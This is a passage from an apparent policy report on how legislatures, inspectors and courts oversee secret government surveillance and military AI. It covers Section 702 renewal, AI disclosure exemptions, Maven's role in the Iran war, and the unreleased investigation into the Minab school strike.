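Horsley's wording gives some indication of how firmly he knew things. He was "reassured to find" that AI was not making decisions, which is a finding. He had an "impression" that staff understood the need for human checks. He "was informed" by the agencies that some gaps in the paperwork were being closed. An assurance of this kind misled Britain's inspectors in the Agent X case.

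The finding about decisions also depends on what counts as a decision. Suppose a tool sorts 100,000 intercepted messages and passes 500 to analysts, who read each one carefully before acting. An inspector could truthfully report that AI made no decisions, even though nobody read the other 99,500 messages. If the tool misunderstands a dialect, the analysts may miss a real threat or spend months on harmless people. The classified report may address this risk, but the public version does not.

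A bigger worry is that Horsley could vouch only for the systems he knew about. The agencies had not yet built their central register, so he could have missed an AI feature that nobody had recorded. The Pentagon has far more staff to count its AI uses and still thinks its figure is too low. New Zealand's agencies are much smaller, which makes a complete list easier to compile, but Horsley's complaint about scattered guidance suggests he did not have one.

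There are still good reasons to believe him. He does not work for either agency, he had access to their classified material, and he criticised their records in public. He will also have to examine their AI again, since he is now negotiating with the agencies over how his office will monitor it. That gives him less reason to flatter the people who run it.

Stellar Wind offers a rough check on how far such summaries can be trusted, because the public could eventually compare the 2009 summary with most of the classified text. What the inspectors published was accurate, though vague about how little the programme had achieved. But they could not mention the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which became the focus of most of the public argument after Snowden revealed it. Readers of Horsley's summary have more reason to worry about a similar omission than about a false statement, and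 they have no way to rule out such an omission.

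## What have legislatures done, and where do their AI rules stop?

Legislators can ask for the classified version of a report like Horsley's. Unlike inspectors, they can also cut off a programme's money, let the law behind it expire, or order an agency to report every year. Congress has tried all of these on secret surveillance, with mixed results. AI is harder for legislators to oversee because most AI disclosure rules exclude military and intelligence bodies.

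### Eight people and no staff

American law requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". The law makes an exception for covert action, meaning operations abroad that the government does not intend to acknowledge. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit notice of these operations to eight people: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee.

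The Bush White House was similarly restrictive about Stellar Wind. After a briefing in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter. He said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope to prove later that he had written it. When the programme leaked in 2005, President Bush pointed out that congressional leaders had been briefed more than a dozen times.

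The briefing gave the White House a defence, but Rockefeller could do very little with what he heard. He could not ask an expert whether the claims made sense, tell other senators or warn the public.

The eight leaders would find a briefing on AI even harder to assess alone. Suppose an official tells them that a model looking for hidden weapons stores is right 90% of the time. If only 100 of the 10,000 buildings in a city are weapons stores, the model will correctly flag 90 of them and wrongly flag 990 other buildings, so about 92% of the flagged buildings will be harmless. A statistician would ask how many of the flagged buildings are harmless, but a senator might not, and the staff member who could have prompted the question would not be in the room.

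Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has members from both Houses of Parliament and its own security-cleared staff. But ministers can refuse it some sensitive information, and the prime minister can remove passages from its reports. In 2018 it abandoned part of its inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees because the government would not let it question the intelligence officers it wanted to hear from.

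### Cutting off the money

In 2003 Congress used a spending bill to close the office running Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research project that aimed to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal records. But a classified part of the bill kept some of the tools for use against foreigners. The journalist Shane Harris reported in 2006 that parts of the work had moved to a research group at the NSA under new names.

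Congress can withhold money most easily from a programme with a name and a budget line. An AI model delivered as an update to mapping software the military already pays for has neither.

### The power to publish

The Senate can publish classified facts against the president's wishes. Under Senate Resolution 400, which created the intelligence committee in 1976, the committee votes for release and tells the president, who has five days to object. If he does, the full Senate can debate in secret and vote to publish anyway. The Senate has never overruled a president this way. The House has a similar rule, and its intelligence committee used it in 2018 to release a Republican memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. President Trump wanted the memo published, so the House did not need to override him.

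A member of Congress can also act alone, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. Colleagues can still punish a member who reveals secrets, for instance by removing the member from the committee that provided access to them.

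Members who want to keep their access therefore tend to hint. In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden said that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" to learn how the government had secretly interpreted surveillance law. Two years later he could not publicly correct James Clapper's false answer about phone records. People call these cryptic warnings "the Wyden siren", according to The Intercept's *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA's Biggest Backers* (2026). From them, the public can learn that something secret is wrong, but not what it is.

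### What the USA FREEDOM Act changed

After Snowden's leaks, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015. Besides ending the bulk collection of phone records, it made three changes to the secrecy around surveillance:

- The government must review the surveillance court's significant opinions for release and publish as much of them as practicable, or at least a summary.
- The court must appoint a cleared outside advocate when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds this inappropriate.
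- The government must publish yearly counts of its surveillance, and companies may publish how many orders they receive, but only in bands.

The first two soon proved useful. In 2018 outside advocates argued that the FBI's procedures for searching intercepted messages were inadequate. The court agreed that the FBI was not keeping proper records of its searches for Americans, and an appeals court upheld the main finding. The government published the opinions in October 2019. Before 2015, the judge would usually have heard only from the government, and the public would probably not have seen the ruling without a leak.

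The bands work less well, because a company that reports between 0 and 99 orders may have received none or as many as 99. Twitter wanted to publish exact figures, but in 2023 the Ninth Circuit let the government stop it.

The government's own counts were also incomplete, because the act exempted the FBI from reporting how often it searched for Americans' communications. The FBI did this more than any other agency. The first figure the government published, in 2022, was as many as 3.4 million searches in a year. Some of those were repeats, and a large share came from one hacking investigation, but outsiders could not have guessed the scale while the FBI didn't have to report it.

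### A renewal drafted around a secret

Section 702, the 2008 law that Amnesty challenged, lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. The law expires every few years unless Congress renews it, so the agencies have to keep asking for renewal, and members have their best chance to demand changes when they do.

In April 2024, a House amendment to require a warrant before officials search Section 702 data for information about Americans failed on a 212 to 212 tie. Congress then renewed Section 702 for two years, wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into law, set a 180-day limit for reviewing court opinions for release, and let certain congressional leaders attend the surveillance court's hearings.

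The same renewal shows how secrecy can distort a law's wording. The surveillance court had ruled that one kind of company did not have to help with collection. Officials would not say publicly which kind it was, though press reports pointed to data centres. Congress could not name the companies without revealing the secret, so it extended the duty to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants. Senator Mark Warner, then the committee's chairman, promised to narrow the wording later. In June 2026 a bill to do so was still a proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

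By the FBI's figures, recorded searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose 34% to 7,413 in 2025. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the intelligence director described searches as having "slightly increased" in 2025. Wyden (2026), in *FISA*, a Senate speech, added that the most sensitive searches, which can cover journalists and elected officials, had more than tripled and that the FBI would not say why. He could ask about the increase because the counts were published, but publication did not force the FBI to explain it.

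### The law expires and the collection continues

Section 702 came up for renewal again in April 2026. On 17 March, the surveillance court had approved another year of collection in a secret opinion, but it had also found what Senator Wyden called major compliance problems that affected Americans' constitutional rights. Wyden told the Senate that a secret interpretation of Section 702, which several administrations had relied on, was a separate problem. He could describe it only in a classified document, which he urged other senators to read in a secure room.

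House leaders tried to renew the surveillance powers for five years, then for 18 months. Both attempts failed, and Congress settled for an extension to 30 April (NPR Illinois, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026). That day the House voted 261 to 111 to extend them again, to 12 June (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026).

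Wyden had held up the second extension until he got a concession. The committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, accused him on the Senate floor of distorting classified material and warned that "one of these days there are going to be some consequences", but Cotton and Warner agreed to ask the administration to release the court's opinion within 15 days. The administration missed their 15 May date, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*. Cotton and Warner could have asked their committee to begin the process for publishing the opinion under Resolution 400. On 3 June, Wyden (2026) again directed senators and their cleared staff to a classified letter, this time about the court's findings.

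A deal to renew Section 702 for three years looked possible until President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting intelligence director. Democrats who usually support the intelligence agencies refused to renew the law while he was in line for the job, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). The law expired on 12 June.

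Very little changed, because the law's transition rules keep existing court approvals in force until they expire. Agencies can therefore continue collecting until 17 March 2027. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025.

This grace period weakens the threat of expiry, because agencies lose nothing for months. But it also makes refusing to renew less risky. In *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*, the Brennan Center accuses the programme's supporters of falsely claiming that collection would "go dark" to push members of Congress into voting for a bill without reforms.

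If there is no new law by March 2027, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Cotton and Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, have asked the administration to draft an executive order, which would not go to a vote in Congress, to fill the gap if necessary.

The 180-day limit for reviewing the March opinion ran out on 13 September. Eleven days later, Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the opinion was still secret. WIRED reported that the court had objected to search filters that let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the required approvals or records. According to WIRED's account, relayed in VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff gave officials until 6 November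 to explain the delay. On 24 November, EPIC, the privacy group that lost its case over Google and the NSA, sued to obtain the opinion.

The leaders of both parties on the intelligence committees want to restore Section 702 before the new Congress arrives in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, quotes Wyden's hope that reform has support "on both sides of the aisle". If the plan succeeds, members will have voted on Section 702 extensions twice since March, and then on a longer renewal, while the opinion about its abuses stayed secret.

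### American rules on AI

Congress has much less help in overseeing government AI use than in overseeing surveillance, where the law provides for a court to review the programme and for figures that Congress can compare each year.

Since 2020, American civilian agencies have had to list their uses of AI and publish most of those lists. In late 2024 they reported more than 1,700 uses. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish such lists, and other departments can leave out their national security systems. The Pentagon's figure of 378 uses became public only because GAO asked for it.

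President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 partly filled this gap. A framework issued with it banned some uses of AI and made national security agencies keep a yearly inventory of the uses with the greatest potential for harm. These rules lasted until 5 June 2026, when President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance".

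Trump's memorandum ordered officials to write a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September, including reporting requirements. It told them to match the rules for civilian systems "to the extent appropriate", which means they could bring back an inventory. It also ordered a classified annex. Agencies that make an exception to keep working with a company that breaks the new policies must report it to two White House aides, but the memorandum does not order any report to Congress.

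The National Security Presidential Memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls such assurances lip service. The ban adds little, since unlawful surveillance was already prohibited, and Wyden complains that the government's interpretation of the law is itself partly secret.

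Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* reports that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was working on its own AI policy in March 2026, with the stated aim of faster adoption. The official who discussed the modernisation effort spoke anonymously.

Congress has written some military AI rules, mostly about weapons and management. The defence act passed in December 2024 requires a yearly report to the defence committees, until 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Under an earlier act, the Pentagon must notify those committees within 30 days if it changes its policy on such weapons, and Trump's memorandum directed it to change that policy. The act passed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models and a committee to plan for more advanced ones. The intelligence authorisation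 that passed with it required the NSA to write a guide to protecting advanced AI from theft.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Software that suggests a target to an officer who then orders the strike falls outside that definition, so the yearly report can leave it out. Members who want to know about it have to ask, as some did in letters about the strike on Minab in Iran.

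More rules may follow. A Senate committee approved new ones in July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to put safeguards in this year's defence bill. Supporters of Section 702 want to attach its renewal to the same bill, which negotiators from the two chambers had not finished by mid-November.

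### European and British rules

The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. Because the exemption is limited to exclusive use, the act applies if police later use an army's image-recognition software to look for suspects. The act also requires police to register certain high-risk systems in a part of its database that is open to regulators but not to the public. The same rule could have applied to intelligence agencies, but governments wanted them left out.

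The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, which the United States, Britain and the EU have signed, does not cover national defence. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect human rights law.

In Britain, central government departments must publish records of the significant algorithms they use, but the intelligence agencies are exempt. The agencies also have their own data protection regime, as the ICO's *Scope and key definitions* explains. A minister can certify that national security requires an exemption from much of that regime.

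Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* describes what outsiders can learn under these rules. The group had to rely on leaks, vague procurement notices and officials' speeches. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 wrote publicly that their agencies used AI for tasks including summarising and finding key facts in large amounts of data. In July 2025 the British government gave its fund for national security technology another £330 million over four years. But nothing requires the agencies to disclose which systems they use, on whom, or how often those systems fail.

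British agencies still need warrants to intercept messages, and the commissioner's inspectors can examine what the agencies do with those messages. The study's conclusion that the agencies use AI "with few guardrails or consequences" is therefore too strong if it means that no law applies. Privacy International (2025) made a more precise complaint to a parliamentary committee, saying that for nearly a decade the government has passed up chances to give its use of AI a specific legal basis. Inspectors therefore apply rules about collecting data to systems whose main effect comes from analysing it. Sir Brian Leveson, the commissioner, has said that AI and other new technologies present "new and growing challenges", according to Computer Weekly.

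| Rule | Who or what is exempt | Who still receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| US inventory of AI uses | The Pentagon, intelligence agencies and other national security systems | Congress and its auditors, if they ask |
| US memorandum of October 2024 (rescinded) | Uses below its threshold for high impact | Officials inside the executive branch |
| US memorandum of June 2026 | Depends on the policy it ordered | Two White House aides, for exceptions to the contract rule |
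| US reports on autonomous weapons | AI that only advises a person | The defence committees of Congress |
| EU AI Act | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Nobody, under the act |
| Council of Europe convention | National defence; national security if a government chooses | Nobody, for national defence |
| UK algorithm records | The intelligence agencies | Nobody, under this rule; inspectors can examine surveillance |

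### The case for the exemptions

Governments have reasonable grounds for keeping these uses off public lists. An inventory entry might name a supplier or reveal that an agency has no tool for a certain language, and an adversary could combine several entries to learn more. Some civilian rules also make no sense here. A bank can tell a customer that an algorithm turned down a loan, but an intelligence agency cannot tell a suspected spy that an algorithm picked out his emails.

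A further reason in the EU is that its treaties leave national security to member states. Their governments also argue that the laws of war suit military AI better than product regulation does. The Trump administration's reason is speed. In its memorandum, it complains that earlier governments "imposed undue bureaucracy" and says that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties.

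These are good arguments against publishing every detail, but they are much weaker against telling cleared overseers. A committee's staff can keep a classified inventory secret, and compiling one need not delay a system's use by long. Most of the exemptions in the table remove the duty to publish without requiring agencies to report in secret instead. The FBI's exemption from counting its searches worked the same way.

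### Two black boxes

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former National Security Council lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that telling overseers may not be enough. The first black box is the secret agency, which outsiders cannot see into. The second is the AI system, whose workings even its users may not understand, so an overseer with clearance to see inside the agency may still not understand how its AI works.

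Ordinary oversight depends on asking officials for their reasons. A committee investigating a mistaken raid can ask an analyst why she thought a house belonged to a militia, and then check whether her informer was reliable. If she answers that a model gave the house a score of 0.91, the committee can check nothing further unless somebody can explain the score. The agency's own lawyers and commanders have the same difficulty. Deeks worries that they will be unable to tell whether a use of AI is lawful or effective, or to justify it properly, and that the outsiders who would normally notice the problem are not allowed to look.

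Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned a House subcommittee that government and commercial secrecy could together hide training data and decision-making from auditors and courts (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, 2026). He wants Congress to write its own law on classification, which presidents now control largely through executive orders.

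One objection to Deeks is that human judgement is opaque too. Analysts cannot fully explain their hunches, and their explanations may be wrong. An AI model is easier to examine in one respect, because an inspector can run it on 10,000 old cases with known answers and count its mistakes, which nobody can do with an analyst. But the inspector needs the model, the cases and someone who knows how to design the test. Rockefeller had none of these, and most overseers now lack at least one, so Deeks's point holds for them.

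Deeks suggests that Congress borrow from its covert action law, which requires the president to approve each operation and tell the intelligence committees. Applying this approach to the riskiest uses of AI would make a senior person responsible for each use and ensure that somebody in Congress knew about it. But the same law also lets the president tell only eight people, so a version for AI would need to guarantee that cleared technical staff could attend the briefing and test the system afterwards.

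## How have governments answered when asked whether AI was used in an attack?

In early March 2026, as American forces bombed Iran, the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee lacked the kind of briefings that Deeks proposes. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat, said Congress needed far more information about how the military was using AI in the strikes. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman, did not know whether a person was always involved in approving them. "My plate is full already," he told NOTUS for its article *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. "I'm not looking for detail like that." Rob Wittman, another Republican on the committee, was confident that a person was always involved.

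Officials have since praised AI's overall contribution to the war, but they have not said whether AI contributed to the war's deadliest known mistake, a missile strike on a primary school.

### The raid on Caracas

On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed several sites in Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The next month the Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Anthropic's AI model Claude in the operation, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The report, which To Vima (2026) also carried, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Defense Department declined to comment.

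Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* cites two unnamed sources who said the military had used Claude during the operation as well as in preparing for it. Axios could not find out what Claude had done. The military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence, which may suggest its role in the raid but does not establish it.

Anthropic said it could not discuss whether the military had used Claude, or any other model, "for any specific operation". This is closer to a true NCND reply than the Pentagon's "no comment", because it covers every operation and would be the same if no model had been used. But a company's refusal is not a decision under an information law, so nobody can appeal against it.

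A senior administration official then told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid, and that the question had caused concern at the Pentagon. The official did not say whether the software had been used. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon. A contract dispute between them grew worse.

The Pentagon had one good reason for silence. According to Axios, Claude was then the only model of its kind available on the military's classified systems, so confirming that the raid's planners had used a language model there would have identified the supplier. That reason became much weaker once the press had named Claude.

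### What officials say about AI in the Iran war

The Pentagon said much more about its use of AI in its next campaign. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, released a video about the American operation, Epic Fury. He said his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) points out that he named no systems. According to a transcript on Dailymotion, he introduced his examples of innovation as "at least the ones that aren't classified".

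Cooper repeated the message at a Pentagon briefing on 16 April, saying he had met teams using AI "every single day" (New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*, 2026). Two weeks later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that AI gave the military an advantage in "targeting cycles". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand objected that she had not yet heard him rule out letting AI make final targeting decisions (Lee's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, 2026). At the same hearing Hegseth said that humans stay in the loop when AI is involved in military decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That is a weaker assurance than the one Gillibrand wanted, since a person who quickly approves a list drawn up by software is also in the loop.

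The most specific acknowledgement came on 14 May from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee, Stanley (2026) named the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform, and wrote that in just weeks they had "enabled U.S. forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets". He also said they had cut targeting times "from days into seconds", although he later said the time needed to synchronise targeting had fallen from weeks to hours. Maven had over 50,000 users. Stanley did not mention any mistaken strike.

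Palantir built Maven, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program for planning strikes. It can suggest targets, help staff rank them and recommend weapons. It also uses language models such as Claude to summarise documents (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Senior officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify its top-priority targets in Iran (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

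The American Bazaar called another statement by Stanley the first official admission that AI was being used to bomb Iran. Stanley had said that xAI's Grok was one of four models "currently capable of supporting national security applications". Cooper and Stanley had already said more than that, and Stanley's statement about what Grok can do does not establish that anyone used it in a strike.

Stanley's testimony probably counts as official acknowledgement in an American court, so the Pentagon could hardly refuse to confirm that it has records about Maven's use in the Iran war. But as the *Wilner* case showed, a government can admit to a programme and still refuse to say whom it affected, so the testimony may not help someone who asks about an attack on a particular building.

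### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. It was once inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*).

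Iranian officials have put the death toll at more than 175 and at 168. On 9 April the Minab prosecutor lowered the second figure to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 dead, including 123 children, all identified by name, though another passage in its record gives a minimum of 152. The lower totals are more convincing because they rest on lists of individual victims, but American legislators and news reports have mostly kept using 175.

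Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found American forces were probably responsible. On 11 March the New York Times reported that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault. A US official and another person gave The Washington Post (2026) a similar account. The Pentagon did not acknowledge these findings.

### What Congress asked about AI

On 11 March, 46 senators wrote to Hegseth demanding a swift investigation, according to The National. The next day, 121 House members sent a letter led by Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026). They asked ten questions, one of them about AI, and wanted answers by 20 March.

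The Pentagon's reply did not address the AI question. It said that Central Command had appointed an investigating officer from outside its own chain of command and would "share the results of this investigation with Congress once it is completed". The House members quoted this reply in a further letter on 8 October, published by the Office of Rep. Jason Crow (2026). Officials' public statements elsewhere answer only part of what they had asked:

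| What the members asked | What officials have said in public |
|---|---|
| What role does AI have in selecting targets and assessing intelligence? | It sifts data, and Maven helped forces strike 13,000 targets |
| What role does it have in legal decisions? | Nothing specific to Iran; Stanley says AI agents give staff guidance on the law of armed conflict |
| Do people review its output, and at what point? | People make the final decisions; nothing about when they check |
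| Did Maven or other AI identify the school as a target? | No answer |
| If so, did a person verify the target? | No answer |

Members of Congress later stopped raising AI in their letters. Senators wrote on 13 July and House members on 8 October, mainly to get the investigation released, and neither letter mentions AI. The House members also asked about other strikes.

### The unreleased investigation

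On 19 May, Cooper testified to the House Armed Services Committee. Smith asked him, "Can you at this moment acknowledge that that mistake was made?" Cooper replied that the investigation was very complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026)). When Representative Sara Jacobs asked him to confirm the New York Times report of American fault, he "did not deny or confirm" it (News Times (2026)).

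Cooper also said the investigation was nearing its end (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026) and promised to release the results (Miami Herald). It may already have been further along than that. Members of Congress have said that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command had held on to it (KEYT). In June, ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) said the report was believed to have been finished in May.

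That month senators from both parties added a penalty to their draft of the annual defence bill. It would limit Hegseth's office to 25% of its travel funds until he handed over the unredacted investigation and several others. President Trump said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us."

On 13 July, 25 Democratic senators gave the Pentagon a week to finish its investigation of the Iran school strike and send Congress the complete report. Their letter also demanded a public version, a briefing and a plan to prevent similar errors (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). A Pentagon official responded, "The investigation is ongoing" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

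Witnesses at a congressional hearing on AI targeting on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI shortens the time people have to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern applies to Cooper's assurance about final decisions, which leaves out how long people have to make them.

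By 8 October the Pentagon had neither released the findings nor publicly accepted responsibility. The House members asked for a date by which they would receive the findings and set a deadline of 26 October for an answer.

### Old data, missing staff or AI

The best-supported explanation is that the military used outdated intelligence. According to press reports that the senators summarised in July, an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. The analyst entered the note in a digital tool not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times without correcting the database.

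When Bloomberg asked the Defense Intelligence Agency about the databases it runs, a spokesperson did not directly address the flaws and instead referred to the thorough work of the agency's analysts, according to The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's software for developing targets had displayed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that the military ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). These accounts are consistent with each other, but they come from unnamed sources, and the investigation that could confirm them is still secret.

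Critics also blame staff cuts. Central Command's team for preventing and investigating civilian harm has reportedly shrunk from ten people to one. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supports such teams, has gone from more than thirty staff to seven. Part of their work was knowing where schools and other civilian buildings were. Hegseth told senators that the department had "every resource necessary". The database was wrong in 2019, years before the cuts, but the cuts might explain why nobody caught the error in 2026. No public evidence shows that the missing staff would have reviewed this target.

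The evidence that AI caused the strike is weaker. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human analysts. They said the base was probably on a list of fixed targets built over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. People would have reviewed the target again in the day or two before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but Albergotti could not establish whether anyone did. He argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since even an internet search could have found the school.

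Officials told The New York Times (2026) that investigators had examined whether AI models, data-crunching programs or other technical means of gathering intelligence were to blame. The Pentagon has not published an answer.

AI could also have contributed to the attack by speeding up targeting, even if it didn't select the school. The military reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven, according to Just Security. That is an average of one every 86 seconds. Officers may have had longer than that to check each target, because many teams work at once and much of the preparation happened earlier. But commanders working at that pace have less time to follow up a warning about old data. If that happened, outdated intelligence and reliance on AI would both help explain the attack.

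Stanley's figures make it likely that Maven was involved somehow. He credited the two systems with helping to strike more than 13,000 targets, and in the same month Cooper told senators that American forces had used 13,629 munitions, according to The Intercept (2026). Munitions are not the same as targets, but the similar numbers suggest that Stanley was describing most of the campaign. Maven might have suggested the base as a target, or only displayed an entry that people had approved years before. It might also have displayed the warnings that people ignored, if it was the software that CNN's sources meant. The public record does not show which of these happened.

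### Why "under investigation" is different

An official who says that something is under investigation accepts that the question deserves an answer and promises one later, while an official who gives an NCND reply claims a right not to answer. Congress can try to enforce the promise. Senators could tie Hegseth's travel money to the report because the Pentagon had said it would produce the report and give it to Congress.

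The reply also reveals more than a refusal to confirm or deny would, because the military would not normally investigate a strike it was sure someone else had carried out. In May, Cooper said Minab was the subject of the only active investigation into civilian casualties from the war, which set that strike apart from thousands of others.

The Pentagon's denials make its refusal to confirm or deny even more revealing. On the day of the Minab strike, an attack on a youth sports hall in Lamerd killed 21 people. The Pentagon denied responsibility, though that denial may be wrong, since weapons experts say the damage is consistent with an American missile. According to the October letter from the Office of Rep. Jason Crow, the Pentagon at first denied responsibility for Minab too. By May, Cooper would neither confirm nor deny that American forces were at fault there. Retreating from a denial looks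 like an admission. British officials try to avoid this kind of inference by refusing to deny even false allegations about informers.

"Under investigation" is in some ways harder to challenge than a refusal to confirm or deny (NCND). A requester can appeal against an NCND reply, but a general who tells Congress that an inquiry is continuing has not refused anything, so there is no decision to contest. The Pentagon also set no date for finishing, so it can repeat the answer for as long as it is reviewing the report, and the delay can look like care. A formal request for the report would at least set a legal deadline, because American agencies normally have 20 working days to respond and the requester can sue if they don't.

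The promise also covers only the results of an inquiry into the strike. The Pentagon never agreed to answer the House members' question about AI. Congress could receive the final report it demanded, learn that an old database entry was to blame, and still not know whether Maven displayed the entry, ranked it or flagged it as stale.

### Israel's answers

Israel has been more willing than the United States to argue about what its targeting systems do. In November 2023, during the war in Gaza, its military announced on its website that it was using an AI system called Habsora, or the Gospel, to "produce targets at a fast pace". The military said the system made recommendations that people then checked.

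In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, described another system, Lavender. Six unnamed intelligence officers said it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.

The military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It told the Guardian that the system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

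This reply confirms that something existed but disputes what it was. It is more useful than an NCND reply because it makes a claim that evidence could disprove. An inspector with access could find out whether the database gave people scores and how long officers spent checking them. But outsiders had only the conflicting accounts of the military and the unnamed officers, and a bereaved family could not learn from the general description whether Lavender had marked their relative.

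### Confirming the tool but not its role

The Iran war fits a pattern in which officials confirm the kind of tool they use but not what it did in a particular strike. Cooper acknowledged the use of AI tools in general, and Stanley named Maven, but neither explained AI's part in the attack on the school. Israel fits the pattern less closely because it volunteered the Gospel's name but rejected the press's description of Lavender. The raid on Caracas does not fit because the Pentagon would not confirm that its forces had used any AI.

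This selective disclosure could lead the public to underestimate AI's part in failures. In testimony asking Congress to support significant investment in AI, Stanley credited Maven with speeding up thousands of strikes but did not mention Minab.

However, the Pentagon may advertise AI as a general capability but avoid discussing its use in any single operation, not just in failed ones. It declined to discuss Claude even after it succeeded in capturing Maduro. This explanation would be much less convincing if officials credited AI with a particular successful strike while still saying nothing about its role in Minab.

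Secrecy about Maven's role in Minab now protects fairly little. Iran already knows the system's name and roughly how widely American forces used it, because Stanley published both. Iran would learn little more from confirmation that Maven had displayed an old entry for the school, since the press has already reported that the entry was out of date. A full account of which databases feed Maven might reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit, but the Pentagon could leave that out of a public summary and give it to the armed services committees in secret.

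## Can the company that supplies an AI model see how it is used?

Anthropic probably could not tell Congress whether Claude was used in the Minab strike. When the Pentagon runs Claude on a classified network, the company cannot read the prompts, see the answers or switch the model off. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but the company could not check for itself whether the military complied.

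### Who holds the logs

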